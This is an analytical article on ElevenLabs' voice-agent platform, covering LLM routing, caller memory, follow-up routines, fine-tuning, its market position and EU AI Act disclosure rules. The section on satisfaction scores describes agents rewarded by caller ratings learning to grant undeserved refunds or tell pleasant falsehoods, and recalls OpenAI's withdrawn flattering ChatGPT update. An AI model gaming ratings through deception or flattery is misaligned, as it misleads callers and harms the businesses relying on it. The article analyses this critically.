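A router that runs before the LLM starts delays every reply, including the easy ones. A small LLM on nearby servers could keep that delay short. ElevenLabs says that one small LLM it has hosted, Qwen3-30b-a3b, produces its first sentence in under 150 ms, and a router needs to output only a label. A 150 ms delay would still raise the typical wait in ElevenLabs' latency budget from 680 ms to about 830 ms. The extra call time would cost only about 0.2 cents over ten turns.

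The router could hide some of this delay by starting before the caller has finished, as ElevenAgents can already do with the LLM. But if the shop's caller adds "because I need half of it sent somewhere else" to a simple shipping question, the router has to choose again. Detecting the end of the turn and judging the difficulty both depend on those last few words, which is another reason to do them in the same system. Murphy doesn't say whether the engine does this.

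Trying the small LLM first is even harder to do quickly. The agent may have to take back the small LLM's answer if it speaks it as it arrives, but waiting for a check delays every reply. ElevenLabs' guardrails typically take 200 to 500 ms to check a reply, and a quality check would probably take about as long. The small LLM's first sentence takes another 150 ms, so the frontier model would start 350 to 650 ms late on a hard turn. The small LLM could fill the time with "Let me look into that", much as GPT-Live keeps talking while another model reasons. This works best if hard turns are rare, since callers would soon tire of the phrase.

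Switching LLMs can also change how the agent talks. The TTS voice would stay the same, but one LLM may be chattier or apologise more than the other, so the agent would sound to the caller like one person whose manner suddenly changes. A shared system prompt helps, although LLMs can follow the same instructions differently.

A more serious problem is that the new LLM inherits the old one's mistakes. If the small LLM has told the caller that a refund is possible, the frontier model has to honour the promise or withdraw it. If the small LLM copied the order number incorrectly, the frontier model may reason carefully about the wrong order. During triage, the agent collects the facts that everything else depends on, so it isn't always safe to use a small LLM there.

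The handover can also go wrong. In November ElevenLabs fixed a fault that could make an agent repeat its reply or run words together when a backup LLM took over in the middle of a turn. Such handovers should be rare when they happen only after a failure, but an engine that changed LLMs several times in an ordinary call would depend on every handover working. Choosing the LLM before the reply starts would avoid this particular fault.

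Spoken requests also give few clues to their difficulty. "Cancel it" is only two words, but the caller may have three orders, one of which has already shipped. "Yes" may authorise a payment. Another caller may talk for a minute about a ruined birthday and only want to know when the parcel will arrive. A router that reads just the latest turn, or uses its length as a guide, will get these cases backwards. Giving the router the whole conversation and the order record would help, but would cost more and take longer.

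Routing by a request's possible consequences may be safer than routing by how hard it sounds. The shop could require the frontier model whenever the agent is about to use a tool that moves money or cancels something, and let a classifier choose in other cases. But the LLM decides when to request a tool, so a small LLM could fail by not requesting the refund tool. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether customers will be able to add such rules to the Interaction Engine.

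### The router in ChatGPT

The best-known router in everyday use launched with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasons, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals including how often users switched models themselves.

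The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its switching system had been broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users weren't getting the more capable of its two versions. Within a week, OpenAI had given paying users a menu with three options: the fast version, the reasoning version, or automatic switching between them.

The router also changed how often people used reasoning models. Altman reported that the share of users who used one on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Most free users had never selected a reasoning model by hand, so the router increased their use of the slower, more expensive model.

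The same thing could happen to businesses. A router saves the shop money if it uses a frontier model for everything, but if it uses a small LLM for everything, the router would raise its LLM cost, without caching, from 2.6 to 6.8 cents a call. The increase could still be worth paying if the router prevented even a few failed refunds.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic routing for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. *Wired* reported that these users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still choose a reasoning model themselves. It also said that many people didn't want to wait for a reasoning model, even when it would give a better answer, and that the router had hurt the number of daily users.

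A caller is even less patient and has fewer ways to recover from a bad choice of LLM. A ChatGPT user who gets a poor answer can select another model and ask again, but the shop's caller doesn't know there are two LLMs and will probably ask for a person or hang up.

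## What else the summit added: memory, follow-up work and custom models

The Interaction Engine works during a call, while most of ElevenLabs' other announcements for people who build agents deal with the time between calls. Memory would carry details from one call to the next, Routines would do the follow-up work, and fine-tuning would use past calls to improve the models. None of these was ready at the summit, and Murphy describes all three in the future tense.

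### Memory

An agent normally starts each call with no record of the last one unless the business supplies it. With Memory, the agent would recognise a returning customer who has passed an identity check and recall what they said before. After each conversation, it would summarise the call as a structured record, with labelled entries instead of a full transcript, and update that record when the customer came back.

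Murphy's example is a phone subscriber who mentions that he is moving in March. The company's CRM probably has no field for a customer who may move soon, so the detail would usually be lost, but memory saves it. When he calls in April, perhaps about something else, the agent asks whether he'd like to transfer his service to the new address and "retires the old one".

This only works if the software records the actual month when the subscriber says "next month", because the phrase means something else by April. He mentioned only the move, so the agent still has to ask for the new address. The move may also have fallen through, and Murphy doesn't say whether the agent waits for the subscriber's answer before it retires the old address. It should wait, because otherwise the subscriber could lose a correct address over a plan he abandoned.

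Memory supplements the CRM with details it has no field for, such as preferences, constraints and upcoming occasions. Murphy mentions a customer who prefers Spanish and can only talk after 5pm. The CRM does have a field for addresses, so in the subscriber's case the agent would need a tool call to update it. If that call failed after Memory had saved the new address, the agent would refer to the new address while the company sent bills to the old one. It is probably safest to keep the address only in the CRM and use Memory as a reminder to ask about it.

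A business could already build something similar. ElevenAgents can extract details after a call, the business can store them, and a tool call can fetch them next time. With Memory, the business wouldn't have to build the store or write the code that merges new details with old ones.

Twilio has presented a competing product, Conversation Memory, which combines past conversations, customer profiles and company knowledge. Twilio says it delivers the result in under 200 ms, so an agent could fetch it while greeting the caller. The product is for human staff as well as AI agents, so a caller who asks for a person may not have to start again.

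### Consent, mistakes and deletion

Murphy's description of Memory doesn't cover how customers would consent to it, how they could correct or delete a record, or how long a business could keep one.

People often reveal personal details to call centres in passing. A subscriber might explain a late payment by mentioning a hospital stay, and an "upcoming occasion" might be a baby's due date. Callers usually hear that the company may record the call, but not that software will pick out such details and bring them up months later. European Union data protection law requires companies to tell people what they use personal data for, and it gives health information extra protection. A business could reduce the problem by listing the kinds of detail the agent may save, if ElevenLabs allows this.

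Shared accounts are a harder case. Suppose a woman tells the agent that she is moving out, and her partner later passes the identity check on the same account. The agent could reveal her plans by asking about the move. A CRM can also leak an address, but Memory would store her plan to move before she had acted on it.

The identity check has to withstand cloned voices. Sacra, which publishes profiles of private companies, reports that ElevenLabs has launched a product that analyses live audio to assess whether a caller is human or AI-generated. The product could help protect remembered details, but it can't tell one human caller from another.

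Memory would also make mistakes last longer. If the agent mishears something, it may repeat the error on every later call, whereas without Memory the error may do no harm after the call ends. Murphy writes that the agent's understanding of a customer "compounds with every conversation", but its misunderstandings could also accumulate. If the software saves one wrong detail after 5% of calls, a customer who has called ten times has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having at least one wrong detail in the record, unless something has corrected it.

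Deleting a detail can mean removing it from several places. The subscriber's planned move might be in the recording, the transcript, the Memory record and a CRM note. If the business has used the call for fine-tuning, there may also be traces in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, that nobody can simply look up and erase. Different details also need different time limits. A preference for Spanish may stay useful for years, while the planned move is out of date once the company has transferred the service.

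Memory seems hard to combine with Zero Retention Mode, in which ElevenLabs stores nothing after the call. The business might have to keep the record on its own servers and supply it at the start of each conversation.

### Routines

Routines would run multi-step work before, during and after conversations. Workflows, the existing visual editor, sets the possible paths within a conversation, while a Routine could start the conversation and keep working after it ends.

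In one of Murphy's examples, a Routine screens a mortgage applicant and calls back within minutes. The post doesn't list the steps, but a plausible version begins when someone submits an online form. The Routine checks the applicant's income and deposit against the lender's minimum requirements. The form doesn't give the applicant's employment status, so the Routine starts a call and the agent asks for it. The Routine then writes the answers to the CRM and emails a summary to a mortgage adviser. According to Murphy, starting calls, writing to a CRM and emailing reports would work natively in ElevenAgents.

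The lender would want fixed rules for the screening because an LLM might judge two similar applicants differently, and lenders often have to explain a rejection.

Murphy's other example is a clinic that reminds patients about appointments and offers cancelled slots to people on the waiting list. The Routine has to keep track of what it has already offered. If it phones three patients at once about the same 10am slot, two of them may accept an appointment that is already taken. It needs to hold the slot for one patient for a limited time, then release it if they haven't accepted.

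Repeated steps are another risk. Since 26 November, ElevenLabs has enforced time limits on requests to the ElevenAgents API, and its advice to developers for handling timeouts includes trying again after a delay. That is fine for looking something up, but if the request was to phone a patient, the call may have started before the timeout without the clinic's software recording it, and trying again could ring the patient twice. Developers usually solve this by giving each job a unique number, so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates. Routines would be most useful to small businesses if they did this automatically.

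Routines also run with nobody on the line to object. A caller who hears "I'm going to charge your saved card" can interrupt, but if a Routine cancels someone's appointment overnight, they may not find out until they arrive. Businesses should probably start with work that is easy to undo, such as reminders and reports.

Until Routines arrives, customers can run follow-up work on their own servers. On 17 November ElevenLabs made that a little easier by letting developers define an agent's tools in Python or JavaScript, according to Releasebot.

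### Fine-tuning on a business's own calls

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. ElevenLabs plans to offer it for certain open-source LLMs and for its own voice models. A business would bring data from its live agents, choose a measure such as reliability or customer satisfaction, and work with ElevenLabs' researchers, so at least at first this sounds more like consulting than a self-service feature.

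Because the service only fine-tunes open-source LLMs, a shop couldn't use it on a closed frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could fine-tune a small open LLM to handle its most common requests, and the Interaction Engine might then be able to send that LLM more of the work. This combination is a guess, but it would make both products more useful.

Giving every business its own model needn't be expensive. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram describe using adapters to train models for individual teams. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One common type, LoRA, represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, the thin grids might be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains about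 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A supplier can run one copy of the LLM and switch adapters for each customer. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it will do this.

Staniszewski compared the service to each company having its own reinforcement-learning stack. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, gets a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In one of the simplest versions, the change to the model's weights after a reply is proportional to:

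(R − b) × ∇ log P(reply)

Here R is the reward, b is the average reward, and ∇ log P(reply) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that reply more likely. Suppose callers rate the agent out of 5 and the average is 4. For a call rated 5, R − b is +1, so training makes the agent's replies on that call more likely. For a call rated 2, R − b is −2, so training makes the replies on that call less likely, and by twice as much.

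In Staniszewski's comparison, the agent's calls are the attempts and the business's chosen measure is the reward. But a caller gives one rating for the whole call, so if one of the agent's ten replies was wrong, a rating of 5 rewards that reply too. Such errors average out only over many calls. A business would probably retrain on large batches, because changing the model after every call would be unwise, although Murphy writes that businesses can "continuously optimize based on each new interaction".

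Old calls also show only how people reacted to what the agent said. Finding out whether a different reply would have worked better requires trying it on live or simulated callers.

ElevenLabs made a similar promise at its first summit, in November 2025, when it announced Agent Coaching & Evaluation, a feedback system to help agents "learn from every interaction". Fine-tuning would put the learning into the models themselves.

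### When satisfied callers are the wrong target

A customer satisfaction score (CSAT) usually comes from a short survey after the call. It's reasonable to measure, but training on it is risky because callers can be happy with an agent that did the wrong thing.

Suppose 100 of the shop's callers each ask for a $40 refund, and 60 of them are entitled to one. An agent that follows the policy gets a satisfaction score of 5 from those 60 and a 2 from the other 40, for an average of 3.8. An agent that refunds everybody averages 5 but gives away $1,600 that the shop didn't owe. Training on satisfaction alone would favour the second agent.

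The shop can block undeserved refunds in its refund software, but it can't as easily stop the agent from telling callers pleasant falsehoods. An agent that falsely says a parcel will arrive tomorrow gets a better rating than one that admits it doesn't know where the parcel is, if the caller is surveyed before finding out. Many callers also ignore surveys, so the training would favour the preferences of those who answer.

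OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. Among other changes, OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward.

A better reward would include what happened after the call. The shop could check whether the agent changed the order correctly and whether the customer called again within a week about the same problem. It could then count a high rating only if the agent had handled the request correctly. This takes more work than a survey and delays the data by a week, but it would be worth doing because a fine-tuned model can repeat a bad habit on every call.

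### Scribe v3 Medical

ElevenLabs already has a specialised speech-to-text model for healthcare, Scribe v3 Medical. Murphy writes that it can, for example, distinguish the name cycloserine, a drug that treats tuberculosis, from cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, and that it recognises thousands of medical terms with "much greater accuracy". ElevenLabs is also working on a model for financial services.

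Murphy gives no error rate for the medical model. The closest figure from the company is for its general model, Scribe v3, which makes 27% fewer word errors than Scribe v2 across 102 languages on FLEURS, a speech recognition test.

Corti (2026), a Danish company that sells medical speech recognition, published worse results for an older ElevenLabs model. In a May test on English medical terms, it reported a word error rate of 18.1% for ElevenLabs and 1.4% for its own model. Corti had an incentive to choose a test that suited it, but the four general models in its comparison all scored between 17.4% and 18.9%, which suggests that special training mattered much more than the choice of general model. If Scribe v3's 27% improvement carried over to Corti's test, ElevenLabs' error rate would fall only to about 13%. Scribe v3 Medical should do better than that, but ElevenLabs hasn't published a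 result that would show by how much.

Word error rate is also a poor guide to safety. It adds up the words a model got wrong, left out or inserted, and divides by the number of words spoken. ElevenLabs' *medical speech to text* calls it the core measure of accuracy for such software. But if a doctor dictates a 100-word note with four drug names and the model writes "cyclosporine" for "cycloserine", the word error rate is only 1%, even though a quarter of the drug names are wrong.

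Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores whether medical terms are transcribed in a form a clinician would accept. Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI, tested seven commercial services on 1,413 real dictations totaling 90.5 hours. The test included Scribe v2 but came before Scribe v3 Medical. A hospital would learn far more from the new model's results on the same recordings than from the cycloserine example.

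### ElevenAI, the Partner Program and the Marketplace

ElevenAI is an app for a company's own staff. TechCrunch reported on it on 13 November, and Webrazzi's *Toplantı notları, sesli dikte ve yapay zeka ajanlarını bir araya getiren yeni* (2026) followed three days later. The app combines meeting notes, dictation in more than 90 languages and connections to AI agents. For ElevenLabs, this extends the interaction layer from customers to employees. It also raises the consent problem again, since one person's app may record everybody else in the meeting.

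The Partner Program and the Marketplace are ways to reach businesses that don't want to build agents themselves. ElevenLabs already worked with outside firms, and its *Commercial Partner Program* invites consultancies, system integrators (firms that install and connect business software) and companies that refer customers. In *Partner Marketing Manager*, an undated job advertisement, ElevenLabs describes integrators as the ones "actually delivering these deployments" and says businesses buy a growing share of their software through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

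Partners would list agents, applications, integrations and services on the Marketplace for ElevenLabs' customers to find. A dentist might buy a ready-made booking agent instead of paying someone to design one. The plan comes from another undated job advertisement, *Partner Programs & Marketplace*, in which ElevenLabs sought someone to take the project "from early concept through launch".

ElevenLabs has run marketplaces before. Sacra reports that its Music Marketplace has paid creators $11 million and that its Iconic Marketplace licenses the voices of celebrities such as Michael Caine. Agents are harder to sell this way. A buyer can judge a voice by listening to it, but a dentist's booking agent needs access to the calendar and patient records, and its worst mistakes may not appear in a demonstration. A marketplace for agents will need a way to test them and to settle who is responsible when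 one fails.

### How much of a customer conversation this would cover

If everything arrives as described, ElevenLabs will have a product for nearly every stage of a customer's call:

| Stage | ElevenLabs' product | Status after the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding, screening and calling the customer | Routines | Promised |
| Recalling earlier conversations | Memory | Promised |
| Listening and speaking | Scribe, Flash and Eleven v4 Turbo | Available |
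| Deciding when to speak | Turn-taking model | Available |
| Choosing an LLM for each part of the call | Interaction Engine | Previewed |
| Looking things up and taking actions | Tools and Workflows | Available |
| Following up afterwards | Routines | Promised |
| Checking how the call went | Post-call analysis | Available |
| Training models on past calls | Fine-tuning | Promised |

The subscriber who moved house would still depend on a lot that ElevenLabs doesn't supply. Other companies usually train the LLM that answers him and run the phone line he calls on. The phone company keeps his address and contract in its CRM and decides whether he has to pay for the transfer. If the new house needs a line, someone has to install it in person.

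## Can ElevenLabs hold the place between businesses and AI models?

ElevenLabs expects nearly every large company to need conversational agents, and wants to supply them. In Murphy's account of the summit, Staniszewski says agents will become "as essential as cloud or payments" within a few years. Cloud and payments companies earn a little each time their customers do business, and customers find them hard to replace. ElevenLabs already charges for agents by the minute, but it is less clear that customers would find the company hard to replace.

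### Who is buying

In September, ElevenLabs (2026) said large organisations brought in 55% of its revenue, up from 40% a year earlier. Its annual recurring revenue rose from about $200 million to about $600 million over the same period. If the percentages apply to those totals, annual revenue from large organisations roughly quadrupled, from about $80 million to $330 million, while revenue from creators, developers and small businesses more than doubled, from about $120 million to $270 million.

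The company hired two executives that month to manage the change. Ashley Kramer, the chief revenue officer, previously led enterprise sales at OpenAI. Ethan Tandowsky, the chief financial officer, came from the payments company Adyen, which he helped take public in 2018. Staniszewski has said ElevenLabs could start preparing for a stock market listing in 2028.

The agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, according to ElevenLabs (2026). Customers have launched 10 million agents, so the average agent has about one and a half conversations a week. A small number of large customers probably account for most of the traffic.

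ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed how much revenue its agents bring in, only that their ARR more than tripled between February and September. This means more than two-thirds of the agents' September ARR was added after February. If the whole company had $600 million of ARR by September, it had added about $250 million since the end of 2025. Unless its other products shrank, agents therefore accounted for at most about $375 million, or just over 60% of the total.

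The real figure could be much lower. At the list price of $0.08 a minute, 15 million conversations a week would bring in about $62 million a year if they averaged one minute, or about $190 million if they averaged three. Even those estimates may be too high, because large customers pay less than the list price and some of the conversations are text chats.

### Revenue growth and the price investors pay

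Some of the 2026 figures come from the company and others from unnamed people or outside estimates:

| Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ARR above $500 million | End of April | ElevenLabs |
| Annualised revenue of $600 million | June | Estimate by Sacra |
| Valuation of $22 billion | September | ElevenLabs |
| ARR of $700 million | November | One unnamed person, through Bloomberg |
| Valuation of $33 billion, in early talks | November | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg |

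ElevenLabs declined to comment on the November figures, according to *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's previous report of this kind turned out to be right. In July it reported early talks about a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $22 billion (Stan, 2026, *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark*), and the $300 million sale closed at that valuation by the end of September. Still, the new talks are for a funding round in early 2027, and the terms could change.

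ElevenLabs' revenue growth seems to have slowed. The company says revenue rose from $350 million at the end of 2025 to more than $500 million four months later, about 9% a month. Growth from $600 million in early July to $700 million in late November would be only about 3% a month. Stanciuc dates the $600 million figure to September, which would make recent growth faster. But Dina reported that an interviewer cited that figure to Staniszewski on stage in July and that he didn't dispute it.

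Investors have been paying more for each dollar of revenue. The February valuation of $11 billion was about 31 times ARR at the end of 2025, September's was about 37 times, and $33 billion would be about 47 times. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, was worth about 29 times its yearly revenue in January. Investors paying the $33 billion price would be betting on something beyond the present business, and the plan to sit between companies and AI models is an obvious candidate.

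ElevenLabs' revenue may also be less secure than "recurring" suggests. Stripe, which handles ElevenLabs' payments and is one of its customers, says ElevenLabs has adopted usage-based billing for new pay-as-you-go plans. A customer on such a plan can move half its calls to a competitor without cancelling the plan.

### What customers have gained

The published results are impressive but hard to interpret. ElevenLabs reports that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster than chat agents among its own customers, but it doesn't explain how it did the analysis. People speak faster than they type, and they may bring different problems to the phone than to a chat window, so these differences could explain some of the gap. The analysis also compares two kinds of AI agent, so it doesn't show whether either does better than a person.

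Revolut, the banking app, uses ElevenLabs' agents to support more than 4 million customers in Britain and the rest of Europe. Sacra reports that the agents cut the time to resolve a problem by a factor of eight, but doesn't explain how this was measured. Much of an improvement like this can come from answering immediately. If a customer used to wait 35 minutes for a five-minute conversation with an employee, an agent that answered immediately and also took five minutes would be eight times faster. Customers would value that, but any agent that answered immediately could achieve it, regardless of how good its voice was.

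In the interview that Anthony reported in December, Kramer also linked interruptible agents to shorter handling times and higher customer satisfaction. But shorter calls aren't necessarily more successful, because handling time can also fall when callers give up.

None of these results gives the share of callers whose problem stayed solved without help from a person. A business could measure that by randomly sending some callers to the agent and others to staff, then counting how many in each group called back within a week. Until a customer publishes such a comparison, the best evidence of value is that large companies keep buying.

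### Suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI and Google supply LLMs to ElevenAgents and also sell their own voice systems. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, while ElevenAgents' list price is $0.08. Neither price includes the LLM that does the harder reasoning. For the extra three cents, ElevenAgents provides workflows, testing tools and ready-made connections to business software, but a company with its own engineers may not need them.

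An AI lab could put pressure on ElevenLabs without cutting off its access to the lab's LLMs. It could offer a discount to businesses that buy its voice model and LLM together, or add a new LLM to its own voice product before offering it to ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs passes on LLM charges without a markup, so if a lab started a price war, ElevenLabs would have to cut its own fee to compete.

On stage in July, the podcast host Jason Calacanis asked Staniszewski whether a voice start-up could outlast OpenAI and Anthropic. "It's the best time to be building," Staniszewski replied. ElevenLabs made a fuller case in September, arguing that in many areas of daily life, how an AI interacts matters at least as much as how it reasons. It said good interaction depends on local habits, the industry and the customer's brand. Its engineers therefore adapt agents for each large customer.

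That's a reasonable argument for having a specialist, but the independent evidence so far doesn't show that ElevenLabs is the best one. In ServiceNow's test of complete voice agents, ElevenAgents scored far below OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 on turn-taking, the part ElevenLabs most wants to handle. The test came before Eleven v4 Turbo and the Interaction Engine, so a new test could give different results.

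ElevenLabs has some protection against its suppliers, because the labs compete with one another and ElevenAgents works with models from several of them. A lab that refused to supply ElevenLabs would lose LLM sales to a rival and might not win the voice business in return. ElevenLabs also plans to fine-tune open-source LLMs, which would protect it further. Once it has downloaded an open model, the model's developer can't raise the price, and a small tuned model may be good enough for routine calls.

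ElevenLabs depends most on rival AI labs when it serves its most demanding customers. In its own example, the Interaction Engine sends complex tasks to a frontier model, and most frontier models come from those labs. Customers who wanted ElevenLabs to store nothing after a call could, by default, choose only Google's or Anthropic's models.

In September ElevenLabs described its approach as "owning the full stack", meaning every layer of the product, though it usually doesn't own the LLM. Emma Norchet of T. Rowe Price called the combination of research, product and deployment "an important structural advantage". T. Rowe Price is an investment firm that co-led the September share purchase, so it has money at stake.

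### Companies that know the customer's business

ElevenLabs also competes with companies that sell finished customer service agents, such as Sierra, and with those that sell the software call centres already use. These companies set up the refund rules, connect the order system and know which calls end badly. They can buy the voice from ElevenLabs or another supplier.

Amazon is one example. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amazon updated Amazon Connect Customer, its own customer service product, aiming to fix complex problems instead of leaving callers on hold. Kramer gave the December interview at Amazon's cloud conference the same week. ElevenLabs is trying to reach businesses through Amazon's cloud while competing with a product Amazon sells there.

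*Knowledge management decides contact center AI ROI* (Villamil, 2026) reports an argument from two industry analysts that also favours these companies. Bob Laliberte and Zeus Kerravala argue that knowledge management is what limits the return on AI in call centres. Knowledge management means keeping a company's policies, product details and instructions correct and easy to find. The analysts weren't discussing ElevenLabs, but if they are right, a shop with two contradictory returns policies will get wrong answers from its AI however good the voice sounds.

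ElevenLabs can respond by having its own engineers do some of this work. That makes the product harder to remove, but requires more skilled people as the number of customers grows. ElevenLabs can also sell speech to the specialists through its API and Speech Engine. It would then earn something whichever agent company won, but the specialists would have the relationship with the customers they served.

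### Could customers replace the voice too?

The design that lets customers change the LLM without rebuilding the rest also lets a business that runs its own chain replace ElevenLabs' voice.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead ElevenLabs' speech models stay. Eleven v4 had a real lead in TTS at its launch, but callers may care less about that lead once every voice is pleasant and clear. STT models already show some sign of converging, since the four general models in Corti's medical test had nearly the same error rate.

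ElevenLabs' best commercial reason to move beyond speech models is probably that an agent platform is harder to replace. A business can switch text-to-speech models by changing a few lines of code and listening to the result, but replacing ElevenAgents would mean rebuilding its workflows, reconnecting the order system and retesting hundreds of situations. Memory would make switching even harder, because the business would also need to move what its agents had learned about each customer. A careful buyer will ask how to export those records before turning memory on.

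Routing could reduce the labs' power over ElevenLabs, because customers will care less which lab made an LLM if the Interaction Engine chooses well. But other companies can build routers too, and the research so far suggests that simple ones often do about as well as complicated ones. Data from millions of real calls showing when a cheap LLM fails would be a more lasting advantage, if customers let ElevenLabs use it.

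### IBM and the width of the layer

ElevenLabs' arrangement with IBM shows how narrow the interaction layer can be. IBM's *Enterprise AI Finds its Voice* (2026) announced in March that ElevenLabs' speech-to-text and text-to-speech models would be available in watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for building and managing agents, giving clients more than 10,000 voices and support for 70 languages. IBM also stressed that clients could choose other models and tools.

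By December, IBM and ElevenLabs were describing a slightly broader arrangement, in which IBM coordinates a client's many agents and ElevenLabs handles the interaction with people. Bruno Aziza, a vice-president at IBM, said in the interview that those agents could come from ElevenLabs, Microsoft or Salesforce.

If a bank's customer calls about a lost card and then asks about a mortgage, IBM's software might decide which agent handles each request, sending the first to a card agent and the second to a mortgage agent made by another company. ElevenLabs would supply the voice for both. The Interaction Engine could still choose the LLM inside an agent that ElevenLabs hosts, but it would not control the other company's agent.

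How much of the layer ElevenLabs supplies depends on how a business buys it. A shop that buys ElevenAgents directly gets listening, speaking, turn-taking, workflows and tools from ElevenLabs, while a bank that comes through IBM may get only the parts closest to the caller. Selling through IBM gives ElevenLabs access to large, cautious organisations that already trust IBM, but IBM keeps the customer relationship and can offer a different voice.

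ElevenLabs can make money from both versions, but they don't justify the same valuation. A company that runs the whole conversation can charge per resolved problem or per minute, while one that supplies speech to another company's platform has to compete mainly on quality and price, as ElevenLabs did before 2024.

### Telling callers that they are talking to a machine

Companies that supply AI that talks to the public also have legal duties. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark synthetic audio. Dina (2026) noted in *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* that the marking rule covers ElevenLabs' core product.

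The law divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the shop sets up an ordinary ElevenAgents agent to answer its calls, ElevenLabs is probably the provider and the shop the deployer. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out who does what:

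| Duty | Who must do it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are talking to AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Tell people about emotion recognition | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

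Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the extra four months to December covered only the marking duty and only older systems. Flash v2.5 was on sale long before August, so it had until 2 December. ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 on 28 September, so that model had to comply from launch if it counts as a new system. Lawyers could argue that it was a new model inside an old system, but the duty has applied either way since 2 December.

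The disclosure duty may be the more awkward one for ElevenLabs. The provider doesn't have to tell people they are talking to AI if that is obvious, but the European Commission wants a strict reading of that exception. ElevenLabs can rely on the exception less as its voices become more human. Callers must be told at the start of their first interaction, so an agent can't wait until somebody asks.

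Providers must also make sure that people get this information no matter who deploys the system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). But ElevenLabs' customers write their agents' instructions. If the shop tells its agent to introduce itself only as "Anna from customer care", callers won't get the information, and ElevenLabs may have failed to meet its own obligation. The simplest solution would be a standard opening notice that customers can't easily remove.

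An audio mark is a signal, in the audio or attached to it, that software can detect and the caller doesn't need to hear. Phone networks compress speech and discard some of the sound, so a mark that works in a downloaded audiobook may not survive a call. The law requires marks to be robust and reliable, taking into account cost and what is technically possible.

The shop has duties of its own if it uses certain features. Software that infers anger from the sound of a caller's voice is likely to count as emotion recognition, which the shop would have to tell callers about. Inferring anger from the words in a transcript probably doesn't count, because the Act's definition depends on biometric data. If the shop clones a real person's voice and callers could mistake the clone for that person, it may also have to label the audio as a deepfake. The provider's hidden mark isn't enough, because people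 must be able to notice the label.

Customers can become providers too. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company that modifies someone else's system with new training data and then puts it into service under its own name. The fine-tuning ElevenLabs has promised could fit that description, and so could an agent that a business builds around its own LLM with Speech Engine. The original provider remains responsible for the original system, so it and the customer will need to agree in their contract who marks the audio and who writes the opening notice. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

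Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the previous financial year's worldwide turnover. On revenue of $700 million, 3% would be $21 million. ElevenLabs could pay that, but losing the trust of banks and governments would probably hurt it more.

Stricter rules will later apply to some of the work ElevenLabs wants its agents to do. From 2 December 2027, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. The requirements may cover an agent that ranks job applicants or decides who is likely to qualify for a mortgage, but may not cover one that only books job interviews.
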